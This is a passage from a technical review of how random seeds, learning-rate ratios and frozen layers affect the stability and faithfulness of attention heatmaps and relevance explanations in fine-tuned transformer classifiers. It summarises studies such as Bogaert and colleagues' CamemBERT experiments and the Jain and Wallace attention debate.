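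### Too sensitive to near-ties, too insensitive to changed values

When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a slight shift can change which word is darkest in a heatmap even if the head's output hardly changes. In long texts, changes in the null space also alter the colours but leave the output exactly the same. A heatmap can also fail to show changes that matter, because fine-tuning the output-value circuit can change how much a word contributes, or which answer it supports, without changing any score. Changes in lower layers can cause either problem. They may reorder the scores of a head that fine-tuning left alone, or change what a position contains while its score stays the same.

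## Repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds

If many words in a heatmap have nearly equal scores, a trivial change in training should reorder them. Researchers test this by changing only the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate all the random choices in a training run. In the most thorough study, the explanations for a hundred equally accurate versions of one model agreed only weakly. Agreement was much higher on tasks that depend on a few informative words. Most of these experiments used relevance propagation rather than raw attention scores, so their results apply only partly to attention heatmaps.

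### Two hundred versions of one classifier

Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French model based on RoBERTa with 110 million parameters, to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They trained it on 8,000 articles from the website of RTBF, a Belgian public broadcaster, and repeated the training 200 times with different seeds. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights, so the seed determined only the starting values of the new classification layers, the order of the training articles, and which neurons dropout switched off at each step to reduce overfitting.

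On 1,000 test articles, the accuracy of the 200 models ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. Different explanations would be no surprise if some models were simply worse, so Bogaert and colleagues looked for a group of equivalent models, whose accuracies do not differ significantly. If a is the highest accuracy in the group, b the lowest, p their average and n the number of test articles, the test is:

z = |a − b| / √(p(1 − p) / n)

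They treated a group as equivalent if z was below 1.96. The 100 most accurate models ranged from 95.4% to 96.6%, which gives a z of 1.94. The usual formula for two separate samples uses 2p(1 − p) instead of p(1 − p) and would give only 1.37, so the test is fairly strict. But "equivalent" here means that 1,000 test articles are too few to tell the models apart. With 10,000, the same gap would give a z of 6.1.

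Equally accurate models can make different mistakes, so Bogaert and colleagues compared explanations only for texts that all the models classified the same way. For each text, they split the 100 explanations into two sets of 50, joined each set into one long list of scores, and correlated the two lists. They repeated this 10,000 times. Identical explanations would give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones would give 0.

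| Text | Correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| News text of 49 tokens | 0.149 | 0.071 to 0.227 |
| News text of 51 tokens | 0.423 | 0.352 to 0.495 |

Differences in accuracy hardly matter here, because all 200 models together gave almost the same correlations (0.152 and 0.395). However, Bogaert and colleagues measured only these two texts in this way, and the results differ too much to assume that either is typical.

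They also compared heatmaps for a news text about a parliamentary motion, which all the models classified correctly. With two of the seeds, the darkest tokens were mainly conjunctions and punctuation, including quotation marks. With a third seed, they were nouns for political actors, such as "gouvernement" and "Union européenne". Depending on the seed, a reader who saw only one of these heatmaps would conclude that the model recognises news by its style or by its subject.

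A logistic regression trained for comparison on 19 countable features, such as the share of adjectives and numbers, gives the same explanation every time, but its accuracy was only 88.9%.

### How relevance propagation works

On its way back from the output to the tokens, relevance propagation splits each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Let z_ij be what unit i contributed to unit j, that is, its activation times the connecting weight. The relevance R of unit i is then:

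R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.8 and received a contribution of 3 from "drags" and 1 from "plot". It passes 0.6 back to "drags" and 0.2 to "plot", so the total stays the same. The rule is exact only for simple layers. For the softmax and other non-linear steps, researchers use approximations based on gradients. Bogaert and colleagues used a version that Chefer and colleagues developed for transformers in 2021, which combines the attention layers using gradients.

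Unlike attention scores, relevance scores also depend on the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the classification layers. Two seeds can therefore produce identical attention maps but different relevance scores, or the reverse.

The experiment suggests that equally accurate models can process the same text differently, if relevance propagation is reasonably faithful. This is a problem for any explanation taken from a single run, including an attention heatmap. The correlations of 0.15 and 0.42 can't be assumed to apply to attention scores, which could be more or less stable than relevance.

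### Raw attention scores agreed more, at least on average

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on SST-2 with five seeds. They ranked tokens by the attention each received, averaged over all heads and layers. The rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.956, but 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, including "not" and "bad" in one test sentence. With only five models, one model ordering a pair differently from the others is enough to exceed that threshold. Caraker and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

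Averaging over all layers probably makes the agreement look higher than it would in a typical heatmap. The five models started from the same pre-trained weights, and Hao and colleagues found that BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds diverge mainly in the last layers. A heatmap of the last layer alone could therefore vary much more between seeds.

Attention was also less stable in networks with no pre-trained layers. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained convolutional and recurrent networks with a single attention layer, using ten seeds. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. The seed had more influence in these networks because it set the starting values of everything except the word vectors. Wiegreffe and Pinter used this kind of variation as a baseline when they tested artificially altered attention.

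### Signal and noise

To compare models by a single number, Bogaert and Standaert separate what the explanations of a text have in common from what varies with the seed:

Signal = variance, across the words, of each word's mean relevance over all seeds
Noise = mean, across the words, of each word's variance over all seeds

In this example, two models disagree about which word matters most:

| Word | Model 1 | Model 2 | Mean | Variance |
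|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| plot | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.0625 |
| drags | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.0625 |

The signal is 0.027 and the noise 0.042, a ratio of 0.65. If the second model had instead given "plot" 0.4 and "drags" 0.5, the signal would be 0.042 and the noise 0.007, a ratio of 6.3.

If many models deviate independently from a common pattern, the correlation between two of them equals the share of variation that comes from that pattern. For the two French texts, only about 15% and 42% of the variation in relevance was common to the models, and the rest depended on the seed.

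In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert point out a weakness in the ratio. If two models swapped their relevance scores for one word, the signal and noise would stay the same, but each model's ranking of the words might change completely. They recommend correlating each model's explanation with the average of the other models' explanations. This gives higher correlations than comparing models in pairs, because averaging removes much of the noise. Under the same assumption of independent deviations, the result is roughly the square root of the pairwise correlation, so 0.15 and 0.42 would become about 0.39 and 0.65.

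### Freezing layers stabilised the explanations and quantising did not

If the seed influences explanations through the weights that fine-tuning changes, changing fewer weights might help. Bogaert and Standaert, in *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, tested two ways to reduce the number of fine-tuned bits, again with 200 seeds and the French articles:

- Freezing kept all the pre-trained layers as they were and trained only the classification layers. This reduced the fine-tuned part from 3.5 billion bits to 18 million.
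- Quantising rounded many of the weights to 4 bits after ordinary fine-tuning.

Average accuracy was 96.0% with both full fine-tuning and freezing, and 96.1% or 96.7% with quantising, depending on the number format. Freezing, unlike quantising, made the explanations of a short and a long text significantly less noisy. The signal hardly differed. Bogaert and Standaert conclude that the number of fine-tuned bits is a poor guide to stability. But they quantised after training, when each seed had already had its full effect, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of training with fewer bits.

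Freezing made the most relevant words vary much less between models. In a text of 51 words, only ten ever ranked among the seven most relevant across 100 frozen models. Across the fully fine-tuned models, most of the words made the top seven at least once.

Freezing also changed which words the models emphasised, so it doesn't just stabilise the explanation that full fine-tuning gives. In a short text about the police, frozen models gave more relevance to "policiers" and "chargé" near the start, while fully fine-tuned models gave more to "selon les journalistes" at the end.

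Bogaert and Standaert warn that freezing layers hides the problem more than it solves it. The frozen layers come from a pre-training run with its own seed, and other seeds might have led to quite different explanations. The problem is even more obvious for attention heatmaps, because if every attention layer is frozen, the heatmap is the same for every fine-tuning seed but shows nothing about what the model learned in fine-tuning.

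Some evidence suggests that pre-training is sensitive to the seed. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared GPT-like models trained from scratch with different seeds. Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable across seeds, and they were even less stable in deeper models. The vectors that the residual connections carry between layers were much more stable. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, made the heads more stable.

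### Stability depends on the task

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, created a task with a known answer from 10,000 ten-word English sentences. Half contained the name "John" and half "James", and nothing else separated the two classes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times, kept 100 equivalent models and compared their relevance scores on 80 texts. All the models were 100% accurate. Their explanations correlated almost perfectly with the average explanation and gave high relevance only to the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable.

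In a second version, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but for texts without "John" the correlation with the average fell to about 0.7, which corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two individual models.

Even this lower agreement is misleading, because no word in these texts was the reason for the answer, yet relevance propagation must still distribute its score over the words. On average, words at the beginning and end of the sentence and next to the replaced word received the highest relevance. Explanations can therefore agree across seeds because the models share positional biases, even when the explanations identify no evidence for the answer.

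Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks and found that explanations were more stable for models that sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics (99.8% accuracy) than for models that sorted the French articles into news and opinion (about 96%). They suspect that the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabulary, while telling news from opinion requires relations between words. This is plausible, but the abstracts were also shorter and in English, which required a different pre-trained model.

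### Sentiment models showed smaller seed effects

An earlier study of BERT came to a more reassuring conclusion. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, fine-tuned it on four sentiment datasets with two initialisations each and correlated the scores from several explanation methods:

| Dataset | Relevance propagation | Attention tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, short (SST-5) | 0.89 | 0.85 |
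| Tweets (SemEval) | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews, long (IMDb) | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Wu and Ong concluded that the initialisation affects explanations only to a limited extent. In the paper on stability metrics, Bogaert and colleagues object that they used only two seeds and did not check that the models were equivalent. Two seeds are few, but comparing models of unequal quality should, if anything, lower the correlations, so the missing check doesn't explain Wu and Ong's high values. The task is a more likely reason, since words like "hilarious" and "repetitive" often determine the sentiment of a review. Wu and Ong also used a different version of relevance propagation.

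Attention tracing distributes relevance using attention scores alone. It was fairly stable across seeds, but when Wu and Ong deleted the words it ranked highest, accuracy fell at nearly the same rate as when they deleted words at random. An attention-based heatmap can therefore look much the same with another seed and still help little in finding the words that matter.

With a correlation of 0.8, about a third of the words in the top quarter would still differ between two models if the scores followed a normal distribution. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, found differences of this size. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models that differed only in the starting values of the classification layers, using only texts on which both models agreed. For BERT on SST-2, the two models shared between 69% and 81% of their top-quarter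 tokens, depending on the explanation method. Across four datasets and four pre-trained models, this share ranged from 52% to 90%. None of the explanation methods used raw attention scores.

Explaining whole sentences instead of single tokens may make explanations more stable. In *More Than Words* (2021), two equivalent BERT models had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of the film reviews. Sentences were often more stable than tokens, though not for every dataset and method.

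Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, fine-tuned ten BERT models pre-trained with different random seeds. Their method, which estimates how much each token contributes to the output of every attention block, gave more similar explanations across the ten models than gradient methods did. However, it leaves out the classification layer, so it cannot detect differences that arise there.

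### Explanations also drift during training

A heatmap may also depend on when training stopped. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measured how much explanations change from one pass over the training data to the next. For each text, the drift is 1 minus the rank correlation between the token scores after the two passes:

drift = 1 − ρ(scores after pass t, scores after pass t − 1)

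Dhayalkar fine-tuned DistilBERT and MiniLM, another small model, on SST-2 and QNLI for five passes with three seeds, and scored tokens by multiplying each input by its gradient. Drift in the explanations fell early, and by Dhayalkar's criterion they had stabilised at the third pass in every run. After that, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

All runs stabilised at the same pass, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The criterion selects the first two consecutive drift values whose average is no higher than the run's median drift. Five passes give four drift values. If these fall steadily, the median is the average of the middle two, so the criterion always selects the third pass, however large the drift still is.

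In another experiment, Dhayalkar added an artificial token to 80% of the training examples as a hint to the correct label. The share of the explanation that fell on this token peaked around the third pass through the training data, while accuracy on clean data remained fairly high. Tracking explanations during training may therefore reveal shortcuts that accuracy does not. But the models were small and the runs were short, and even if one run settles on an explanation, a run from another seed may produce a different one.

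### Wrong explanations, or different models

When equivalent models get different explanations, the explanations may be wrong, or each may be true of its own model. If a film review contains both "dull" and "the plot drags", either phrase supports a negative verdict, so one model could rely mainly on "dull" and another on "drags". Zafar and colleagues suggest such redundancy as one cause of the differences they found.

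Some researchers require functionally equivalent models, meaning models that give the same output for every possible input, to have identical explanations. This requirement does not apply to the CamemBERT models, which were similar only in overall accuracy and could reach the same answer in different ways.

Some of the variation may also be error. Bogaert and colleagues suspect that scoring each word separately adds to the variation, because the model uses more than single words. The results for texts without "John" support this. But the near-perfect agreement on texts with "John" suggests that the method adds little noise when a single word decides the answer.

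A deletion test could help distinguish these possibilities. The tester deletes the words that model A's explanation ranks highest, measures how much the confidence of both A and B falls, and then does the same with B's top words. If each model's confidence falls more when its own top words are deleted, the explanations reflect real differences between the models. If it makes no difference whose top words are deleted, the disagreement is probably noise.

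A faithful explanation of one fine-tuned model is enough to show why that model classified an article as opinion, but a single run can't reliably show which words mark an article as opinion. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a faithful explanation depends on which model happened to emerge from training. Bogaert and colleagues give the example of an automated legal judgment with many different explanations, where presenting only one to the person on trial would be partly arbitrary.

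### How many seeds and texts a check needs

The number of seeds determines how precisely a tester can measure stability. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert give a confidence interval for the average correlation with the mean explanation. If F is the average of the correlations after an arctanh transformation, σ their standard deviation on that scale and m the number of models, the interval is:

tanh(F − 2σ/√m) to tanh(F + 2σ/√m)

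For an average correlation of 0.6 and an assumed σ of 0.3, this gives:

| Equivalent models | Interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 to 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.52 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

Five models are enough to show that explanations are very unstable, but too few to measure how unstable they are. For models of tabular data, Caraker and colleagues similarly recommend at least five models to detect unstable rankings and 25 or more to average them.

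A reliable average explanation can require more. If r is the correlation between two individual models, and the average of k models should correlate at 0.9 with the average of another k, the standard formula for the reliability of averages gives:

k = 9 × (1 − r) / r

For the French texts, this means 52 models at a correlation of 0.149 and 13 at 0.423. At 0.8, which is typical of Wu and Ong's results, three would be enough. But an average is only useful if the explanations vary around a common pattern. If they form separate groups, for example one based on punctuation and one on nouns, the average may not describe any of the models, so it is worth looking at the individual explanations too.

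Two texts are too few, whatever the number of seeds. The correlations for the two French texts suggest a standard deviation between texts of about 0.2. With 20 texts, the average correlation would be accurate to within about 0.09, and with the 80 that Loncour and colleagues used, to within about 0.045. The texts should cover all classes, because stability can differ between them. Texts on which all models agree are likely to be easier, so the tester should report how many texts were excluded because the models disagreed.

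For a model the size of BERT, 25 equivalent models and 50 to 100 texts are a reasonable target. This may require about 50 runs, because only half of the 200 CamemBERT models passed the test of equivalence. The runs would all use the same learning rate, since it can also affect attention. Each CamemBERT run took eight minutes on one graphics processor, and at that speed 50 runs would take under seven hours.

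## Checking how learning rates shaped the attention

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed share the same learning rates, so comparing them can't reveal how those rates affected the heatmaps. The effect can be large. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, trained small transformers whose attention was either sharp or spread widely at nearly the same accuracy. The difference depended on how fast the query-key circuit learned relative to the output-value circuit, which they express as a ratio of learning rates:

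r = η_QK / η_OV

Training usually applies one learning rate to all matrices, so r is 1.

### A model with informative and common tokens

The theory concerns a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward network. The model takes a short sequence, attends from the last token and predicts the next one. Each sequence belongs to a class, which determines the correct next token. In the paper's example, "cat" and "mat" occur only in one class, "dog" and "rug" only in another, and "sat", "ate" and "on" in all classes. "Cat" is therefore informative about the class, while "sat" is a common token and is not.

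Vashisht and Ramaswamy treat each circuit as one matrix that starts at zero. They also assume that the vectors of the informative tokens are at right angles to each other and to those of the common tokens, which average to zero. Under these assumptions, each circuit keeps a fixed direction throughout training and only its size changes, so two numbers describe the whole model:

- The query-key scale, μ_QK, is the amount by which an informative token's attention logit exceeds a common token's.
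- The output-value scale, μ_OV, is how strongly attention to informative tokens favours the correct answer.

For m informative and n common tokens, the share of attention on the informative ones is:

α = m exp(μ_QK) / (m exp(μ_QK) + n)

With M classes, the probability of the correct answer is:

p = exp(α μ_OV) / (exp(α μ_OV) + M − 1)

The prediction depends only on the product of α and μ_OV. A model can therefore be equally confident with sharp attention and a small output-value scale, or with diffuse attention and a large one.

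### Why the two scales grow at different speeds

Let b be the number of different informative tokens in each class. During training, the scales change at these rates:

dμ_OV/dt = η_OV α / (b E)

dμ_QK/dt = η_QK (M − 1) α (1 − α) μ_OV / (M b² E)

where E = exp(α μ_OV) + M − 1

E grows exponentially as the model becomes more confident, and both scales grow more slowly because little error remains to correct. If α stayed near 1, each additional unit of growth in the output-value scale would eventually take about 2.7 times as long as the one before. This is why the output-value scale grows like log t, where t is training time.

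The query-key scale's growth slows for the same reason, but its rate is also proportional to μ_OV. Each small increase in the output-value scale therefore comes with an increase in the query-key scale proportional to r × μ_OV. These increases add up to roughly the square of μ_OV, so the query-key scale grows like r × (log t)² until α approaches 1, when the factor 1 − α stops the growth.

### Ratios of 0.01 and 100

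Vashisht and Ramaswamy simulated these equations for sequences with 5 informative and 50 common tokens, using five classes and 50 different informative tokens per class. The loss approached zero at every ratio they tried. At a ratio of 0.01, attention stayed close to uniform, and at 100 nearly all of it went to the informative tokens.

Solving the equations for the moment when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, a loss of only 0.01, gives these values:

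| Ratio r | Output-value scale | Query-key scale | Attention on informative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.3 | 0.21 | 11% |
| 1 | 16.6 | 1.73 | 36% |
| 100 | 6.2 | 5.54 | 96% |

Uniform attention would put 9% on the informative tokens. At a ratio of 100, an informative token's score is about 250 times a common token's, compared with 1.2 times at a ratio of 0.01.

The common tokens have no effect on the answer at any learning-rate ratio, because the output-value circuit filters them out. The two models rely on the same words, but only one model's heatmap shows this. In a heatmap from the run where the query-key weights learned slowly, the common tokens would still get 89% of the attention.

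### Splitting a circuit into two matrices also changes its speed

Real transformers split each circuit into two matrices. Vashisht and Ramaswamy prove that, if the two start balanced in size, training them resembles training their product with a learning rate that rises as the product grows. Circuits with equal learning rates can therefore still learn at different speeds.

The experiment compared split and single-matrix versions of both circuits on an artificial task with four classes. All versions became confident in the correct answers, but the version that splits both circuits, as ordinary transformers do, often predicted correctly with little attention on the informative tokens. Raising the query-key learning rate shifted attention towards those tokens in every version.

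In another experiment that helps explain this, the researchers fixed the share of attention on informative tokens, trained only the output-value circuit and calculated how much a slightly higher share would reduce the loss. With a split output-value circuit, the loss came close to zero even when that share was only 20%. Above 40%, the benefit of sharpening attention further soon disappeared. The single-matrix circuit learned more slowly, so sharper attention continued to reduce the loss over a wider range.

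### Faster query-key learning on real text

Vashisht and Ramaswamy then trained models on three datasets that mark the relevant tokens. SQuAD asks questions about a passage, HateXplain asks for the classification of possibly hateful posts, and the subject-verb agreement task asks whether a verb should be singular or plural. They first chose a learning rate for the whole model by its validation performance, then raised it only for the query-key circuit. "Concentrated" in the table means that more than half of a text's attention fell on relevant tokens. The arrows lead from the ordinary to the faster setting, averaged over five runs each:

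| Dataset | Query-key rate raised | Test performance | Texts with concentrated attention | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20 times | 56.1 → 56.9 | 12.7% → 43.0% | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.53 |
| HateXplain | 30 times | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 43.5% | 0.41 → 0.32 | 0.40 → 0.48 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 100 times | 92.4 → 93.4 | 41.7% → 76.9% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.24 → 0.30 |

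Test performance hardly changed, but attention became much more concentrated on the relevant tokens. Scores on both deletion tests also improved on all three datasets, with sufficiency falling and comprehensiveness rising. The improvement was clearest on SQuAD. On subject-verb agreement it could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the ordinary models were ±0.17 for sufficiency and ±0.14 for comprehensiveness.

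The faster learning rate produces a different model, which may depend on fewer words. That would improve both deletion scores even if the attention ranking were no more accurate than before, so better scores don't necessarily mean that attention explains the model better.

The size of the effect also varied with the model. The HateXplain and agreement models in the table have one layer. On HateXplain, the share of texts with concentrated attention rose only from 4.5% to 9.9% in a two-layer model and from 8.9% to 12.9% in a four-layer model. Depth alone doesn't explain these smaller gains, because the SQuAD model has six layers and improved by 30 percentage points. But when the researchers combined its layers with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention maps and accounts for residual connections, the average attention on relevant tokens rose only from 6% to 10%.

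Vashisht and Ramaswamy acknowledge that their theory leaves out normalisation and feed-forward networks, and that other differences between the circuits, such as their starting values or weight decay, might have similar effects. They also warn that sharper attention, even on the tokens people marked as relevant, doesn't make an explanation trustworthy. The HateXplain models are also weak evidence about useful classifiers. The one-layer versions classified about 89% of the training posts correctly but only 56% of the test posts.

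### Attention often starts learning late

In the growth equations, the query-key circuit can't change while μ_OV is zero, because attending more to a word doesn't reduce the loss if that word has no effect on the answer yet. Other studies of training from scratch found a similar delay.

Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analysed transformers with very small starting weights. Early in training, the value and feed-forward matrices grew while W_Q and W_K barely changed. If every weight is about 0.01, the main term in the model's output is about 0.01³, because it multiplies three weight matrices (the value matrix and two feed-forward matrices). Any influence of the attention pattern also requires W_Q and W_K, so it is about 0.01⁵, or ten thousand times smaller. In their experiments, W_Q and W_K became active only when the loss had reached a plateau. The same order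 appeared in a two-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, though that model lacked the normalisation that most transformers use.

In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) trained a one-layer model to detect whether a sequence contained a particular symbol. With 50 possible symbols, attention began to favour the right one after about 31 steps and was almost fully concentrated on it after 127. They also prove that the order of training matters for this task. Starting from uniform attention, updating the attention once and then training the output layer fails for at least one symbol, while updating the output layer, then the attention, then the output layer again succeeds for every symbol. The order may matter less in larger models, because on a harder task with four heads, training only the attention did about as well as the three-phase method.

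A pre-trained model is past this stage because its value matrices already carry information that affects its predictions, so fine-tuning doesn't have to begin with the same delay. A new classification layer could still cause a shorter delay, because its random starting weights don't yet reflect which words matter for the task.

### The starting values of queries and keys leave a trace

Initialisation can also change attention without changing performance much. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) trained 36 small language models in which W_Q and W_K started out independent, identical, or non-zero in different columns. Average validation losses ended between 1.191 and 1.197. After training, W_Q and W_K remained more similar in models that had started with identical matrices, with a similarity of 0.45 compared with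 about 0.19 to 0.20 in the others.

They also measured how many directions the queries and keys used, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance in direction i. The ratio is 4 for four equal variances and 1 when only one variance is non-zero. During training, queries generally spread over more directions while keys narrowed to fewer. The gap between them widened in all 54 seed-averaged comparisons.

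To test whether narrower keys cause sharper attention, Gupta and colleagues repeatedly shrank the weaker directions of W_K during training. This sharpened attention, lowering its average entropy from 2.19 to 2.08. Freezing W_K at its starting values raised the entropy to 2.60. Validation loss rose slightly in both cases, from 1.207 to 1.227 with shrinking and 1.217 with freezing. Freezing W_Q also softened attention, so the keys aren't solely responsible.

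The gap may widen mainly in early training. Gupta and colleagues examined successive versions of six public language models and found that the gap grew over the whole of pre-training in only one. In GPT-2 small, it widened quickly at first and then shrank. A fine-tuned model may still inherit some effects of its initialisation, but these results don't show how strong those effects are after a long pre-training run.

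### Record the rates and the trained matrices

Developers use different learning rates for the two circuits, and not always in the direction that sharpens attention. In *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism*, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2024) recommend a higher rate for W_V than for W_Q and W_K because it speeds up fine-tuning and improves accuracy. This makes r less than 1, which would leave attention more diffuse if the small-model theory carries over. They don't base their recommendation on attention maps.

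*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) reports that pre-training was nearly twice as fast in models of up to 1.1 billion parameters when different components had separate learning rates. The query-key rate was 8 times the base rate and the output-value rate was 4 times, so their ratio r was 2, far below the 20 to 100 that Vashisht and Ramaswamy used.

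Copying their multipliers into a large model could be risky. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, pre-trained models of about a billion parameters at a high base learning rate and found that training was unstable unless they lowered the rate for W_Q and W_K. Attention logits are dot products of queries and keys, so when one is large, changes to the other have a larger effect, and the logits can change too much in one step. Fine-tuning uses much lower rates and may tolerate a larger multiplier, but a developer should increase it gradually and monitor the validation loss.

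The choice of which matrices to train is an even stronger intervention, since freezing W_Q and W_K amounts to a ratio of zero. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MNLI with LoRA and compared several choices:

| Matrices trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| W_K | 66.0% |
| W_Q | 80.2% |
| W_V | 86.2% |
| W_Q and W_V | 87.1% |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 87.1% |

Training W_V alone gave accuracy within a percentage point of training all three matrices. Because the query-key circuit was frozen in every layer, the attention maps could change only indirectly. Two models could therefore have almost the same accuracy even if the attention in one had much less opportunity to adapt to the task.

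Before comparing heatmaps from two fine-tuned models, a developer should record which of the four projection matrices each run trained and at what learning rate, along with the optimiser, the number of steps and whether the run used LoRA. All of these affect how fast each circuit learns. If one film-review classifier gives "drags" an attention score of 0.6 and another gives it 0.2, the second may rely on the word just as much but have learned to do so mainly through W_V and W_O.

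### No test yet on large pre-trained models

Vashisht and Ramaswamy did not test fine-tuning on large pre-trained models. Their appendix describes the SQuAD model as fine-tuned, but it has only six layers and vectors of length 300, and they don't mention pre-training it. Their equations also start with both circuits at zero, whereas a pre-trained model already has selective heads and attention sinks. The closest evidence is probably Xia's study of CLIP, in which higher learning rates often made attention more concentrated, but Xia changed the rate for all trained weights together.

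A direct test would fine-tune one pre-trained model at ratios of perhaps 0.1, 1 and 10, with several seeds for each, and compare the runs at equal validation loss. It should also include runs that raise the output-value rate instead, since the experiments on real text raised only the query-key rate. Without those runs, an effect of the ratio would be hard to distinguish from an effect of faster training in general.

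## Testing whether attention scores track what drives the prediction

Two equally accurate models can give the same word very different attention scores, so a high score doesn't prove that the word affected the prediction. Researchers have tested the link between attention scores and predictions by comparing the scores with other measures of importance, replacing them with different scores, and deleting the highest-scoring words. In most of these tests, attention did better than chance but worse than other methods. It is much less clear whether fine-tuning weakens the link, because hardly any studies have run the same test on a model before and after fine-tuning.

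### Weak agreement with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. They used two:

- The gradient measures how quickly the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. They held the attention scores fixed for this calculation.
- Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and measures how much the output changes.

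They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means 70% of pairs are in the same order.

Their main models read the text with a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, here in both directions, so that each word's vector picks up information from the words around it. A single attention layer then combines the vectors for the classifier. For comparison, they trained simpler models that process each word separately before the attention layer. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes of the task:

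| Dataset | Attention and gradient, recurrent | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent | Attention and gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
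| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so a long tail of irrelevant words can lower it. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings contained the same irrelevant words and still agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the weaker agreement with attention. If the vector at "waste" already contains information from the whole review, a high attention score there may have little to do with the word itself. Brunner and colleagues found that the upper layers of BERT mix information from different words in a similar way.

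The correlations don't show which ranking is wrong. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the ground truth, and they acknowledge that how high the correlation should be is subjective.

### Different attention, nearly the same prediction

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled a trained model's attention scores 100 times for each text, without changing anything else, and recorded the median change in the output. For the negative film review in which attention highlighted "waste", the median change was only 0.006.

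For each text, they also searched for attention scores that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the old and new scores came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the film review, the new heatmap highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction stayed the same.

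Diabetes was an exception. When a model predicted that a patient was diabetic, changing the attention scores often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that reliably indicate the disease.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but rejected the substitution test. A model computes its attention scores with parameters that it learned together with all its other layers, so an experimenter can't detach the scores and still claim to be testing that model. The search also produced a separate set of scores for every text, without showing that any single model would produce them all. It had a lot of freedom because an average IMDb review has 179 scores that combine into one output. And attention may provide one valid explanation of a prediction even if others exist.

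These objections are fair, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge some of them, but the substitution test still rules out one common reading of a heatmap. If nearly all the attention can move from "waste" to "was" without affecting the output, then the vector at "was" contains much the same information as the vector at "waste", and the score of "waste" doesn't reliably show where that information came from.

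### Uniform attention and random seeds as baselines

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed checking first whether a model needs its attention at all. They retrained the recurrent models with every word fixed at the same score:

| Dataset | F1 score, learned attention | F1 score, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 |
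| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |

They dropped the two news datasets from further tests because a model that does as well without attention is a poor test of whether attention explains its predictions. This also weakens part of the case against attention as an explanation, since one of the two, 20 Newsgroups, had produced the lowest correlations.

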